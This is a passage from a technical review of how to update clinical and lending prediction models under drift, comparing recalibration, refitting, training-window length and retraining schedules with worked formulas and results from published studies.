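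Isotonic recalibration replaces the straight line with a step function. The analyst sorts recent cases by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed rate falls as predicted risk rises. Suppose four equally large groups have predicted risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and observed rates of 3%, 8%, 6% and 30%. The middle two are out of order, so both get a risk of 7%. A step function can follow a curve that a straight line can't, but each step depends on the few cases in it. Merged cases also become ties, which can change the AUC slightly.

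Partial revision adds a term for each input whose effect seems to have changed. If a new treatment helps only diabetics, one extra coefficient for diabetes may be enough. A full refit discards all the old estimates. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, call a full refit "model revision" and warn that it ignores earlier evidence about the relative strength of the inputs.

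Bayesian updating re-estimates every coefficient but treats the old estimates as evidence. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which each coefficient starts from its previous estimate, with the old uncertainty inflated by a "forgetting factor" $\xi$ of at most 1. Suppose a coefficient was 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and the new data alone give 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. With $\xi = 0.9$, the updated coefficient is about 0.57. At each later update, the weight of this batch of data falls by another tenth, so in the long run the model draws on the equivalent of about ten batches. The baseline risk is re-estimated almost independently of its past value, so it can change quickly.

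### What an intercept correction can repair

When the base rate falls from 10% to 5% in a pure label shift, as in the influenza example, the right intercept correction is the change in the log of the base odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.10/0.90} = \ln 0.474 \approx -0.75$$

This multiplies everyone's odds by 0.474, which leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. A predicted risk of 5% becomes 2.4%, 20% becomes 10.6%, and 80% becomes 65%. Halving every prediction would therefore give the patients at highest risk predictions that are far too low.

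The analyst should estimate the correction from individual outcomes, because a change in the base rate can have other causes. If the rate fell because healthier patients were arriving, and the model already accounts for their better health, the right correction is zero. If a treatment cut everyone's odds by the same factor, the correction must be somewhat larger than 0.75. With 1,000 recent cases and 50 events, the standard error of the estimate is at least 0.145, so the 95% interval for the patient at 10.6% runs from about 8% to 14%.

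An intercept correction fails when the effects of the inputs change. In the earlier example of a model that predicts sepsis from fever alone, the true risk with a fever fell from 20% to 10%, while the risk for everyone else stayed at 2%. An intercept correction brings the predicted total down to the correct 28 cases per 1,000 patients, but it gives patients with a fever a risk of 15%, still too high, and the others a risk of 1.4%, now too low. Adding a slope of 0.68 corrects both risks, but only because this model has a single input.

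Suppose the model also used a lactate result, which still predicted risk as it had before. Two patients might have the same score, one because of a fever and the other because of lactate, but their true risks would now differ. A correction that depends only on the score would give both the same risk. To separate them, the analyst must re-estimate the fever coefficient.

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, combining a large dataset from an older or otherwise different population with a smaller one from the population in which the model would be used. When the effect of one input differed between the two populations, models with an intercept correction had a median calibration slope of 0.75 or 0.81, depending on which data they were first fitted to. Correcting the slope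 as well gave good calibration on average, but calibration varied more between simulated datasets.

### Testing for the smallest adequate update

Vergouwe and colleagues propose a sequence of tests for choosing how far to go. The analyst first fits all the candidate updates to the recent cases. Each test then asks whether a full refit describes those cases significantly better than something simpler. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution. For a model with $p$ coefficients besides the intercept, the steps are:

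1. Test the refit against the old model, with $p+1$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the old model.
2. Test the refit against the intercept correction, with $p$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, correct the intercept.
3. Test the refit against the intercept-and-slope correction, with $p-1$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, use that correction. Otherwise, adopt the refit.

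This is a closed testing procedure, meaning the order of the tests keeps the overall chance of an unnecessary update close to the chosen level, usually 5%. Testing each update separately against the old model would raise that chance. It would also not distinguish between updates that all improve on a badly calibrated model.

In one of the paper's examples, the model estimated the chance that a prostate cancer was indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Indolent cancers made up 20% of the 409 cases in the training data but 49% of those found in 278 men from a screening programme. The refit was far better than the old model (a chi-squared of 326 with 8 degrees of freedom) but not significantly better than an intercept correction (7.3 with 7, $p = 0.40$), so the procedure selected the intercept correction. This correction was 2.58, compared with about 1.4 if calculated from the two base rates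 alone. A full refit would have overfitted, with an estimated calibration slope in new patients of 0.86, or 0.76 if the analyst had used only the first 100 men.

In a second example, a model of death after brain injury needed no intercept correction, even though mortality was 34% in the new data and 24% in the old, because the model's inputs already accounted for the difference. The new data covered 822 patients and 281 deaths, which was enough for the procedure to select a full refit.

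But a significant test does not guarantee a useful update. For a model of serious bacterial infection in 2,019 children with fever, the procedure again selected a refit, with $p = 0.001$ at every step. After Vergouwe and colleagues allowed for overfitting, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.77 and the calibration slope went from 0.96 to 0.94, so the model's owner could reasonably have left it unchanged.

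The procedure extends to outcomes with several categories. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, the opening test for a model with $q$ inputs and $k$ categories has $(q+1)(k-1)$ degrees of freedom, so the number of parameters tested grows quickly with inputs and categories. The tests don't apply directly to opaque models such as tree ensembles, which have no fixed list of coefficients. For those, researchers have used resampling to estimate how accurate each update would be on new cases.

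### Recalibration against refitting over time

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied these options repeatedly to a regression that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The original model was fitted to data from 2,853 American patients in 2007–2009, then updated every quarter from 2010 to 2015. A typical quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, so a full refit on one quarter had only four deaths for each of its 15 parameters. The table compares updates using only the latest quarter with those using the latest eight.

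| Strategy | AUC, 1 quarter | Slope, 1 quarter | AUC, 8 quarters | Slope, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept correction | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| Full refit | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

With one quarter of data, refitting was worse than doing nothing on both measures in the table. A slope of 0.02 means that the predictions were far too extreme. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a creatinine rise of 150% or more, so those data could not determine that input's coefficient. Closed testing gave only partial protection. It led to 12 updates instead of 24, but five were full refits on a single quarter of data. With eight quarters of data, refitting matched recalibration on the Brier score (0.113 for both) but still had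 a slightly lower AUC.

The original model was weak, which limits how far these results generalise. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.115, and even the best strategy barely improved on that. Refitting cannot improve predictions much when the inputs carry so little information. The comparison also assumed that each quarter's one-year outcomes were available by the next quarter, which is impossible in practice.

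Tanner and colleagues tested updates on models of survival time. Their starting point was a Cox model, in which a person's rate of events at time $t$ is a baseline rate multiplied by a factor that depends on the inputs:

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\exp(\beta^T X_i)$$

Here an intercept correction means re-estimating $h_0$ and leaving $\beta$ unchanged. Each scenario has 600 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 people for the original model, followed by five quarters of new data.

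In the scenario without drift, every update left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than not updating did. The original model was fitted to roughly 500 events. A quarter's new data had about 125, or about 25 in the version of the simulation that enrolled new patients every month. Updating therefore replaced the original estimates with noisier ones.

When the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year, all the quarterly updates kept calibration close to ideal, and none improved discrimination. Refitting and Bayesian updating had a clear advantage only when a new treatment arrived that the original model did not include. In the version of this scenario with new patients each month, both methods kept calibration intercepts within 0.02 of zero, compared with between −0.25 and −0.33 for quarterly recalibration and between −0.58 and −1.18 for no update.

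But refitting was often impossible when few people had the relevant combination of treatment and illness. In the hardest scenario, the analyst could refit the model in only 5% of the simulated datasets in the second quarter and 32% in the fourth. Bayesian updating still worked in that scenario because it could rely on the old estimates.

The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated survival times followed the distribution that the method assumed. Tanner and colleagues also updated a model of death from COVID-19, using the records of a million British patients, for which the assumption did not hold. After the first Bayesian update, the model's C-index (the equivalent of the AUC for survival times) was 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the original model. No strategy was best throughout. The model recalibrated on data from August to October 2020, when there were few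 deaths, greatly underestimated the risk of death in the winter wave that followed. Its calibration intercept was 3.16, compared with 0.56 for the original model.

Recalibration worked much better in American hospital data from the same pandemic. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) built models of 28-day survival for patients admitted with COVID-19 to Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. Mortality was 23% in the first weeks of data and 11% in the following two years. After every 500 patients, the software checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. Each update took effect only after a 28-day wait, since nobody would have known the outcomes sooner.

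Over 25,677 later patients, the average gap was 11.9 points for the unchanged main model. Intercept corrections reduced it to 2.1, intercept and slope corrections to 1.6, and re-estimating all the coefficients to 1.4. The AUC was 0.758 without updates and between 0.749 and 0.758 with them. The results were similar for boosted trees, an opaque model in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. An intercept correction alone reduced its gap from 10.9 points to 1.5. A refit with the same inputs reduced the gap equally but had a lower AUC. Levy and colleagues chose recalibration for all their models. They had selected the window length and alarm threshold partly on the patients they then used for evaluation, so the gaps may be somewhat too small, though hardly by enough to change the conclusion.

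The strongest results for refitting come from a problem with far more data. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) trained boosted trees to predict kidney injury at a Kansas hospital, using 2010–2011 records with 28,306 variables. Refitting on each later year's records raised the AUC by up to 0.051 compared with the old model, and the gain grew as the old model aged. Each year had more than 16,000 admissions and at least 2,297 cases of kidney injury. The comparison favours the refitted models because they were trained and tested on records from the same year, whereas a hospital would have had only earlier years' records for training.

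Zhang and colleagues obtained still better results by combining the old model, adapted to the new data, with a new one. They used a small logistic regression to set the weight of each. So the old records were still useful, even with thousands of recent events available.

Together, these studies favour recalibration as the default when the outcome's frequency changes. Refitting is justified only if there is evidence that the inputs' effects have changed or that an important input is missing, and if there are enough events to estimate the new coefficients.

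### How many months of data to use

A longer training window provides more cases, but they are older on average. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose an owner wants to know the current rate of an outcome, which drifts steadily by $d$ a month. There are $n$ cases a month, each outcome has variance $s^2$, and the owner takes the average over the last $w$ months. Sampling error contributes $s^2/(nw)$ to the expected squared error. The average case is $w/2$ months old, so the estimate also lags behind the current rate by $dw/2$. The total is

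$$E(w) = \frac{s^2}{nw} + \frac{d^2w^2}{4}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$-\frac{s^2}{nw^2} + \frac{d^2w}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^* = \left(\frac{2s^2}{nd^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

For an outcome with a rate of 10%, $s^2$ is 0.09. With 500 cases a month and a drift of 0.1 percentage points a month ($d = 0.001$), the best window is the cube root of 360, or about 7 months, and the typical error is 0.62 percentage points. The error rises to about 0.7 points with a window of 4 or 12 months, and to more than 1.2 points with a window of 1 or 24 months, so the owner needs only a rough idea of the right length.

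The best window shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as many cases would only halve it. A refit needs a longer window than an intercept correction because it estimates more parameters from the same cases. If sampling variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters, refitting a model with 15 needs a window about 2.5 times as long.

The lung-transplant data allow a rough check of the formula. Mortality fell by about 0.085 percentage points a month between the original and later periods, and there were about 152 patients a month. With these figures, the formula gives a window of about 13 months for the base rate. Of the windows compared (3, 6, 12 and 24 months), 12 months gave the calibration intercept closest to zero for both kinds of recalibration. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they were in the expected direction.

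If outcomes take $L$ months to arrive, the average training case is $L + w/2$ months old, and the second term becomes $d^2(L + w/2)^2$. With a delay of 12 months, as for many loans, the best window in the example shrinks to about 3.6 months, because each extra month of data makes an already outdated estimate older. The typical error rises to about 1.6 percentage points, and no choice of window can remove most of it. Survival models reduce this problem because they can learn from patients whose follow-up is incomplete. This matters for tasks such as predicting five-year survival in cystic fibrosis, for which *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process* (Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh, 2024) describes a system of repeated updates.

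### When the speed of drift is unknown

The formula assumes steady drift and requires $d$, which an owner rarely knows. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents a method that adapts to the data without needing the size of the drift. The paper proves that the method's error is almost as low as that of a method given the drift in advance. It can also do better than a method that uses a loose upper limit, since an owner who overestimates the drift will discard useful cases. The results cover binary classification and linear regression. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) gives a related method for quantities such as the share of patients with each diagnosis. This method estimates sampling error from the data, which can give a tighter guarantee when the distribution is simple.

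*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) recommends pooling old and new data unless a test detects a harmful shift. Suppose 10% of 6,000 older cases from the past year had the outcome, compared with 60 of last month's 500 cases, or 12%. The 2-point difference is about one and a half times the standard error of last month's rate, so the owner should pool the data and estimate the rate at 10.2%. If 80 of last month's cases had the outcome, or 16%, the difference would be more than four standard errors, and including the older cases would make the estimate worse.

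The reasoning is that a shift too small to detect is usually no larger than the noise in the recent data, so ignoring it adds little error. A slow drift could go undetected in every monthly test and still add up, so the full method considers windows of many lengths. But these guarantees concern the average error over all cases, and a pooled model may still be wrong for a small group whose risk has changed.

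Elayan and colleagues' simulations also support pooling older and recent data when recent data are scarce. With no shift between the two, adding the older data raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 at the smallest sample size and by less than 0.01 when the total sample was four times as large. Even when several kinds of shift occurred together, the model fitted only to recent data did worst, with a median AUC of 0.766 and a calibration slope of 0.73, although its sample met the recommended minimum size. Their own method weights each older case by its similarity to the recent ones. Its calibration varied less than with intercept-and-slope recalibration, but under the combined shifts its median slope was further from 1 (0.81, compared with 0.95 or more).

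Recent data can also lack situations that will return. A seven-month window that ends in September contains almost no influenza cases from the previous winter. The British COVID-19 model recalibrated in a quiet autumn failed in the next wave. Guan and colleagues describe a similar problem in neural networks called catastrophic forgetting, where training on new cases erases what the model had learned about older ones, including rare diseases. The remedies they list include mixing old cases into the new training data, penalising large changes to the model, and freezing parts of it.

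Guan and colleagues also cite a simulation that compared ways of using old data to update sepsis prediction models, based on about 113,000 admissions to four hospitals between 2018 and early 2022. Boosted trees retrained on the full history ended the pandemic scenario with an AUC of 0.868, against 0.811 for the unchanged model. A neural network trained only on each new batch gave mixed results and was sometimes worse than its unchanged version. These results seem to favour using the full history, although the models were also of different types and the researchers retrained only the network's last layers. Dropping the oldest admissions from the trees' training data made no notable difference.

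In the same simulation, old cases could do harm if their labels followed an outdated definition. The researchers trained a model on an early definition of sepsis, then switched to a newer definition based on organ failure. Retraining the trees on a mix of old cases with old labels and new cases with new labels made them worse than the unchanged model for most of the period. After the researchers relabelled every old case under the new definition, retraining on the full history raised the final AUC from 0.852 to 0.877.

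## How often to retrain

Each update takes staff time and carries some risk of error, so an owner who retrains too often can lose more than the extra accuracy is worth. An update policy is a rule for when to update a deployed model and which kind of update to use. Under a calendar policy, the owner updates the model at fixed intervals. For example, the developers of QRISK, a British score for the risk of heart attack and stroke, have updated it every year with the latest patient records, according to Elayan and colleagues. Under a triggered policy, the owner monitors the model and updates it only when there is evidence of a problem.

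### The cost of errors and the cost of retraining

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision as a trade-off between two costs. Over $T$ months (or any other time steps), the total cost is

$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_{r(t),t}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

Here $E_{i,t}$ is the error rate in month $t$ of a model trained in month $i$, and $r(t)$ is the month of the latest training. The owner makes $N$ predictions a month, each error costs $e$, and each of the $R$ retrainings costs $c$.

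The ratio $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a month wrong. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, a wrong decision costs £200 on average, and retraining costs £72,000. Then $\alpha$ is 72,000 divided by 2,000,000, or 0.036, and a retraining pays for itself if it prevents 360 errors.

Computing is often the smallest part of $c$. Regol and colleagues also include the work of staff who collect and clean data and deploy the new version, and they note that a new version generally brings more risk. They expect $\alpha$ to be low for small models that are quick to adjust and high where each version needs extensive validation, as in most hospitals and banks. The formula leaves out harm from changing individual predictions unless the owner adds it to $c$.

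### A square-root rule

If a model decays steadily, the best interval follows from a short calculation. Suppose the error rate rises by $d$ a month after training and retraining brings it back to its starting level. An owner who retrains every $k$ months has a model that is $k/2$ months old on average, so drift adds $dk/2$ to the error rate. Retraining adds $\alpha/k$ a month. Compared with a model that was always new and cost nothing to retrain, the extra monthly cost (in units of $eN$) is

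$$F(k) = \frac{\alpha}{k} + \frac{dk}{2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

$$-\frac{\alpha}{k^2} + \frac{d}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{d}}$$

If the lender's error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month ($d = 0.002$) and $\alpha$ is 0.036, the best interval is the square root of 36, or six months. The extra cost is then 0.012 a month, half from errors and half from retraining. It rises to 0.015 if the lender retrains every three or twelve months, and to 0.037 if it retrains every month.

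So the owner needs only rough estimates of $\alpha$ and $d$. An interval twice or half as long as the best one adds 25% to the extra cost, and only a fourfold error in $\alpha$ or $d$ would make the interval that wrong. Regol and colleagues also found that their method tolerated a badly estimated $\alpha$. On one dataset, only a large error in $\alpha$ raised the total cost by more than 1%, although that total includes errors that no retraining could have prevented.

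The lender can also use the rule as a trigger. At the best interval, drift has added $dk^2/2 = \alpha$ errors since the last training, so the lender could retrain whenever drift has caused 360 extra errors. This happens every six months under steady drift, and sooner if the drift speeds up.

### An upper limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues prove a limit on how many retrainings the best schedule can contain:

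$$R^* \le T - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}$$

$L$ is the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one step apart and tested on the same data. In the lender's case, a model that is one month older always has an error rate 0.002 higher, so $L$ equals $d$. Over 12 months, the limit is $12 - \sqrt{18}$, or about 7.8, so the lender can retrain up to seven times.

The best number of retrainings is much lower. The table shows the combined total of extra errors and retraining charges over a year that starts with a new model, assuming the retrainings in each schedule are optimally spaced.

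| Retrainings in the year | Extra errors | Retraining charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.116 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.252 | 0.262 |

One retraining at mid-year is best, as the square-root rule suggests, and seven would cost far more than none.

The limit is loose because its proof overestimates how much the last retraining can save. The monthly saving is at most $L$ times the number of months since the previous retraining, and it lasts for the months that remain. The proof replaces both numbers of months with the largest value either could take, but they can't both be that large because they share the same stretch of time. A retraining late in the year has few months left in which to save anything, and an early one replaces a model that is still fairly new. The product of the two numbers can therefore reach only about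 a quarter of what the proof allows.

The proof also allows for the earlier retrainings all happening in the first few months, which would leave a long gap in which the last one could save more. If the lender spaced seven retrainings evenly, they would be six weeks apart. The last would save $0.002 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 0.0045$, an eighth of its charge, whereas the formula allows for a saving of up to $0.002 \times 5^2 = 0.05$.

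The limit is more useful for ruling out retraining altogether, which it does when the right-hand side falls below 1, but it is conservative even then. For the lender, retraining stops being worthwhile at an $\alpha$ of 0.084, but the limit rules it out only above 0.242. On one of Regol and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the best schedule contained no retraining once $\alpha$ reached about 0.5, but the limit ruled it out only above 0.96. They had to estimate $L$ from the largest difference they observed, so a single unusual month can make the limit even looser.

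### Forecasting whether a retraining will pay

Real drift is seldom steady, and a model's owner cannot know next year's error rates. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes a method for this problem called CARA, which weighs the cost of retraining against a "staleness cost", the increase in a model's errors on cases like those it now has to classify. CARA estimates this increase from cases with known outcomes, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. One version retrains when the estimated staleness cost passes a threshold, another retrains when the accumulated staleness cost does, and a third searches for the best fixed retraining interval.

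Regol and colleagues object that a staleness cost assumes the task stays equally difficult. Suppose a model's error rate was 10% when it was new and is now 16%, but a model trained today would still get 15% wrong because borrowers have become harder to predict. The staleness cost is 6 percentage points, but retraining would lower the error rate by only 1. Regol and colleagues' formula counts all errors, so it compares 16% with 15% plus the cost of retraining. For the same reason, $d$ in the square-root rule should measure how far an old model falls behind a new one, which may be less than the rise in the old model's error rate.

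Using this formula requires a forecast of how well models that do not yet exist will perform. Regol and colleagues' method produces one as follows:

1. Train a model on each past batch of data and test it on the later batches.
2. Fit a small linear regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the model's age, and how far the average inputs have recently moved.
3. Use the regression to predict future error rates for the current model and for possible new ones, with a probability distribution around each prediction.
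4. Add up the future costs of retraining now and of keeping the current model. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.
5. Refit the regression when new results arrive, and repeat.

Because step 4 uses a high percentile, the method chooses the option that does better in a bad case. This usually worked slightly better than comparing median costs.

Regol and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets: electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, reviews of computer games, wildlife photographs and two synthetic problems. The method could retrain at any of eight time steps in each dataset. Its total cost, averaged over a range of values of $\alpha$, was the lowest on six datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on flight delays. The method's cost was 18% below that of the next best method on wildlife photographs and 5% below on electricity prices, but less than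 half a percent below on three other datasets.

The results for electricity prices show why a policy should depend on the cost of retraining. The table compares the forecasting method with the threshold version of CARA and with ADWIN, the drift detector described earlier.

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
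| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |

ADWIN ignores retraining cost, so it retrained equally often in both cases. It therefore had the highest cost of these methods when retraining cost was high, although it beat CARA when retraining cost was low. The forecasting method adapted better, but at the lower retraining cost it still retrained less than half as often as would have been best.

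The comparison with CARA is not quite direct, because Regol and colleagues had CARA minimise total error instead of the increase in error it was designed for. The comparison therefore tests how the two methods decide when to retrain more than what each was designed to minimise. None of the datasets comes from a hospital or lender, and each batch's outcomes were available by the next step. A lender that waits a year for outcomes would have much less data to forecast from. The experiments also measured only classification errors, so a model could become badly calibrated without the method reacting. The method works with any bounded loss, however, so an owner who cares about the predicted probabilities could use the Brier score instead.

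### Fixed schedules in a hospital and in retail

The most detailed comparison of retraining schedules comes from a study at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used data from 409,307 emergency visits between July 2018 and June 2024. When a nurse first assesses a child, their model combines several types of classifier to estimate the chance of admission. They trained the model on the first year and simulated its use over the next five.

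Besides the AUC, the study measured how well the model forecast the demand for beds. Each day's forecast was the sum of the children's predicted probabilities of admission. The bed error is the average size of the difference between that forecast and the number of children the hospital admitted, which averaged about 38 a day.

| Retraining | Mean AUC | Mean bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
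| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every 2 months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every 2 years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining gave nearly equal results. Williams and colleagues call the two slower schedules "non-inferior" to weekly retraining, but they base this on finding no statistically significant difference. A proper non-inferiority test would set an acceptable difference in advance and show that the true difference is smaller. Still, a difference of 0.16 beds a day is unlikely to matter to a hospital that admits 38 children.

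The benefit of each extra retraining falls quickly as retraining becomes more frequent. A hospital that moves from yearly to monthly retraining does 11 more retrainings a year and reduces its bed forecast error by 1.35 beds a day. Each extra retraining therefore avoids about 45 bed-days of error, where one bed-day means a forecast that is wrong by one bed for one day. Moving from monthly to weekly adds 40 more retrainings a year, each of which avoids only about 1.4 bed-days, and even that difference may not be real.

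The AUC of the model that was never retrained fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6 because it predicted too few admissions. The AUC of the model retrained weekly also fell, from 0.851 to 0.838, so about a quarter of the decline in AUC would have happened even with weekly retraining. But the weekly model's bed error improved from 2.47 to 1.78.

Among the slower schedules, retraining more often did not always give better results. Retraining every three months gave a larger bed error than retraining every six, and yearly retraining did slightly worse than retraining every two years. When a model is retrained only a few times, its accuracy depends on whether one of those retrainings happens soon after a major change. In Perth the inputs changed most from January 2022, when COVID-19 cases in Western Australia were at their highest. The slow schedules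 might rank differently in another hospital.

Frequent retraining was unusually easy in this case because each run took about five minutes on four graphics processors and the hospital soon knew whether a child had been admitted. Williams and colleagues counted only the cost of computing. If clinicians had to validate every version, $\alpha$ would be much higher and the best interval longer. They also did not test regular recalibration without retraining, which might have achieved much of the improvement, since the AUC differed so little between schedules.

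Retraining could not remove errors caused by unpredictable demand. Even with weekly retraining, the average bed error was 5.0 in the third quarter of 2021, when the number of visits varied most from day to day, compared with 1.3 in the second quarter of 2024.

Sales forecasts need much less retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models that each learn from thousands of products at once. The two datasets were daily sales of 28,298 product-and-store combinations at Walmart and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. The schedules ranged from weekly retraining to none during a test year. Without retraining, point forecast error rose by less than 5%, except for CatBoost, a type of boosted trees. For the online sellers, retraining less often slightly improved accuracy.

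Zanotti attributes this to stable demand, with no strong trends or concept shift in either dataset. It probably also helped that forecasting models use recent sales as inputs, so even an old model's forecasts rise when a product starts selling faster. A sepsis or credit model has no equivalent input showing whether recent patients with similar records developed sepsis or similar borrowers defaulted. Only recalibration or retraining can add that information.

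On the Walmart data, every model's predicted ranges for future sales became less accurate as the time between retrainings grew, although the loss was negligible when that time was short. Retailers use the upper end of these ranges to decide how much extra stock to hold, so a retraining schedule that seems harmless for the average forecast can still lead to empty shelves. The test covered only one year, and a model that goes longer without retraining might do worse.

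### Triggered updates compared with yearly retraining

Researchers compared triggered retraining with retraining on a fixed schedule in US veterans' hospitals, using a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation (passing a thin tube into the heart). They applied three policies to 90,295 procedures from 2013 to 2019, the six years after the model's development.

| Policy | Updates in six years | Observed cases per 100 predicted |
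|---|---|---|
| No update | none | 75 |
| Yearly retraining | 5 retrainings | 94 |
| Monitoring with triggered updates | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 101 |

The triggered policy needed fewer updates than the yearly policy and had better calibration, but part of this advantage may have come from the type of update rather than its timing. According to Elayan and colleagues, the yearly policy built a new model each time from the previous year's data, while the triggered policy chose among several kinds of update and also used older data. A yearly policy with the same options might have done as well.

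The better calibration also made little difference to the model's main use, comparing the quality of care in 18 regions. Under both updating policies, 16 regions performed as expected and two did increasingly badly. With the unchanged model, by contrast, most regions wrongly appeared to have fewer kidney injuries than expected.

In lending, Rahman and Tabassum tested a triggered policy on their 1.35 million American loans. Each year, the policy calculates a drift score from changes in the inputs. If the score is low, it leaves the model unchanged. If the score is moderate, it recalibrates the model, but only if the calibration error has also passed a limit. If the score is high, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if calibration or AUC has become unacceptable. Rahman and Tabassum assumed, rather than measured, costs of 5 units for retraining and 1 for recalibration.

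| Policy, 2010–2018 | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error (ECE) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |

The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. It achieved about 60% of the gain in AUC from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost, but only 30% of the improvement in calibration. Yearly recalibration improved calibration more and cost less. A lender that uses the model's predicted probabilities to set interest rates might therefore prefer yearly recalibration.

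The evidence for the triggered policy is weak. The policy was meant to reduce volatility, but there are only nine yearly results, and its uncertainty interval for volatility overlaps almost completely with that of yearly retraining. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the drift thresholds by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years used for the results, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. The original model was trained only on loans issued before 2010, in the dataset's first two and a half years. That period probably had far fewer loans than later years, so the single retraining may have helped partly by providing more data.

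The preprint also shows signs of poor checking. It contains leftover citation markers that lead to no source. It reports a cost of 12 units for the triggered policy, but one retraining and two recalibrations should total 7 at its stated unit costs. The extra 5 may be the initial training, but the model that was never updated also needed initial training and is listed at zero. Correcting the total would lower the triggered policy's cost, but such errors reduce confidence in the other figures.

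Regol and colleagues' experiments offer a more controlled comparison because they test a threshold version and a fixed-interval version of the same method, CARA. The threshold version had the lower total cost on six of the seven datasets. The fixed-interval version did better on the wildlife photographs and in a preliminary test on school yearbook photographs taken between 1930 and 2012.

### When each policy makes sense

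Triggered updates have the greatest advantage when changes are large, sudden and rare. Suppose a change occurs every two years on average and raises a model's error rate by 5 percentage points until the owner retrains it. With $\alpha$ still at 0.036, the best calendar policy is to retrain about every six months, which gives an extra loss of 0.012 a month. Most of these retrainings are unnecessary, and after a change the old model stays in use for three months on average. If monitoring detects the change within a month, a triggered policy reduces the extra loss to about 0.0036 a month.

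False alarms reduce this advantage because each one triggers an unnecessary retraining. In this example, the advantage disappears at about three false alarms a year.

Retraining on a fixed schedule is better suited to slow, steady decay, especially where there are few cases. At the lender's rate of drift, the error rate rises by 1.2 percentage points in six months. If it started at 10%, the model's owner would need about 2,500 recent outcomes for that rise to equal two standard errors. A hospital with 500 cases a month would take five months to collect them, and by then a scheduled retraining would almost be due. A fixed schedule also makes validation and approval easier to plan.

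Late labels hurt both policies. For a lender in the example of sudden changes, waiting 12 months for outcomes adds a penalty of 0.025 a month under either policy, more than all the other extra penalties combined. Retraining more often can't shorten this wait.

Some changes have a known date, such as a new coding system or a software update. Davis and colleagues recommend that hospitals look out for these and adjust the affected models in advance, for example by matching old codes to new ones. This avoids the wait for the next scheduled update and the period of bad predictions before an alarm. Hospitals need staff who know which models use which inputs, and adjusting for some changes still requires data from after they happen.

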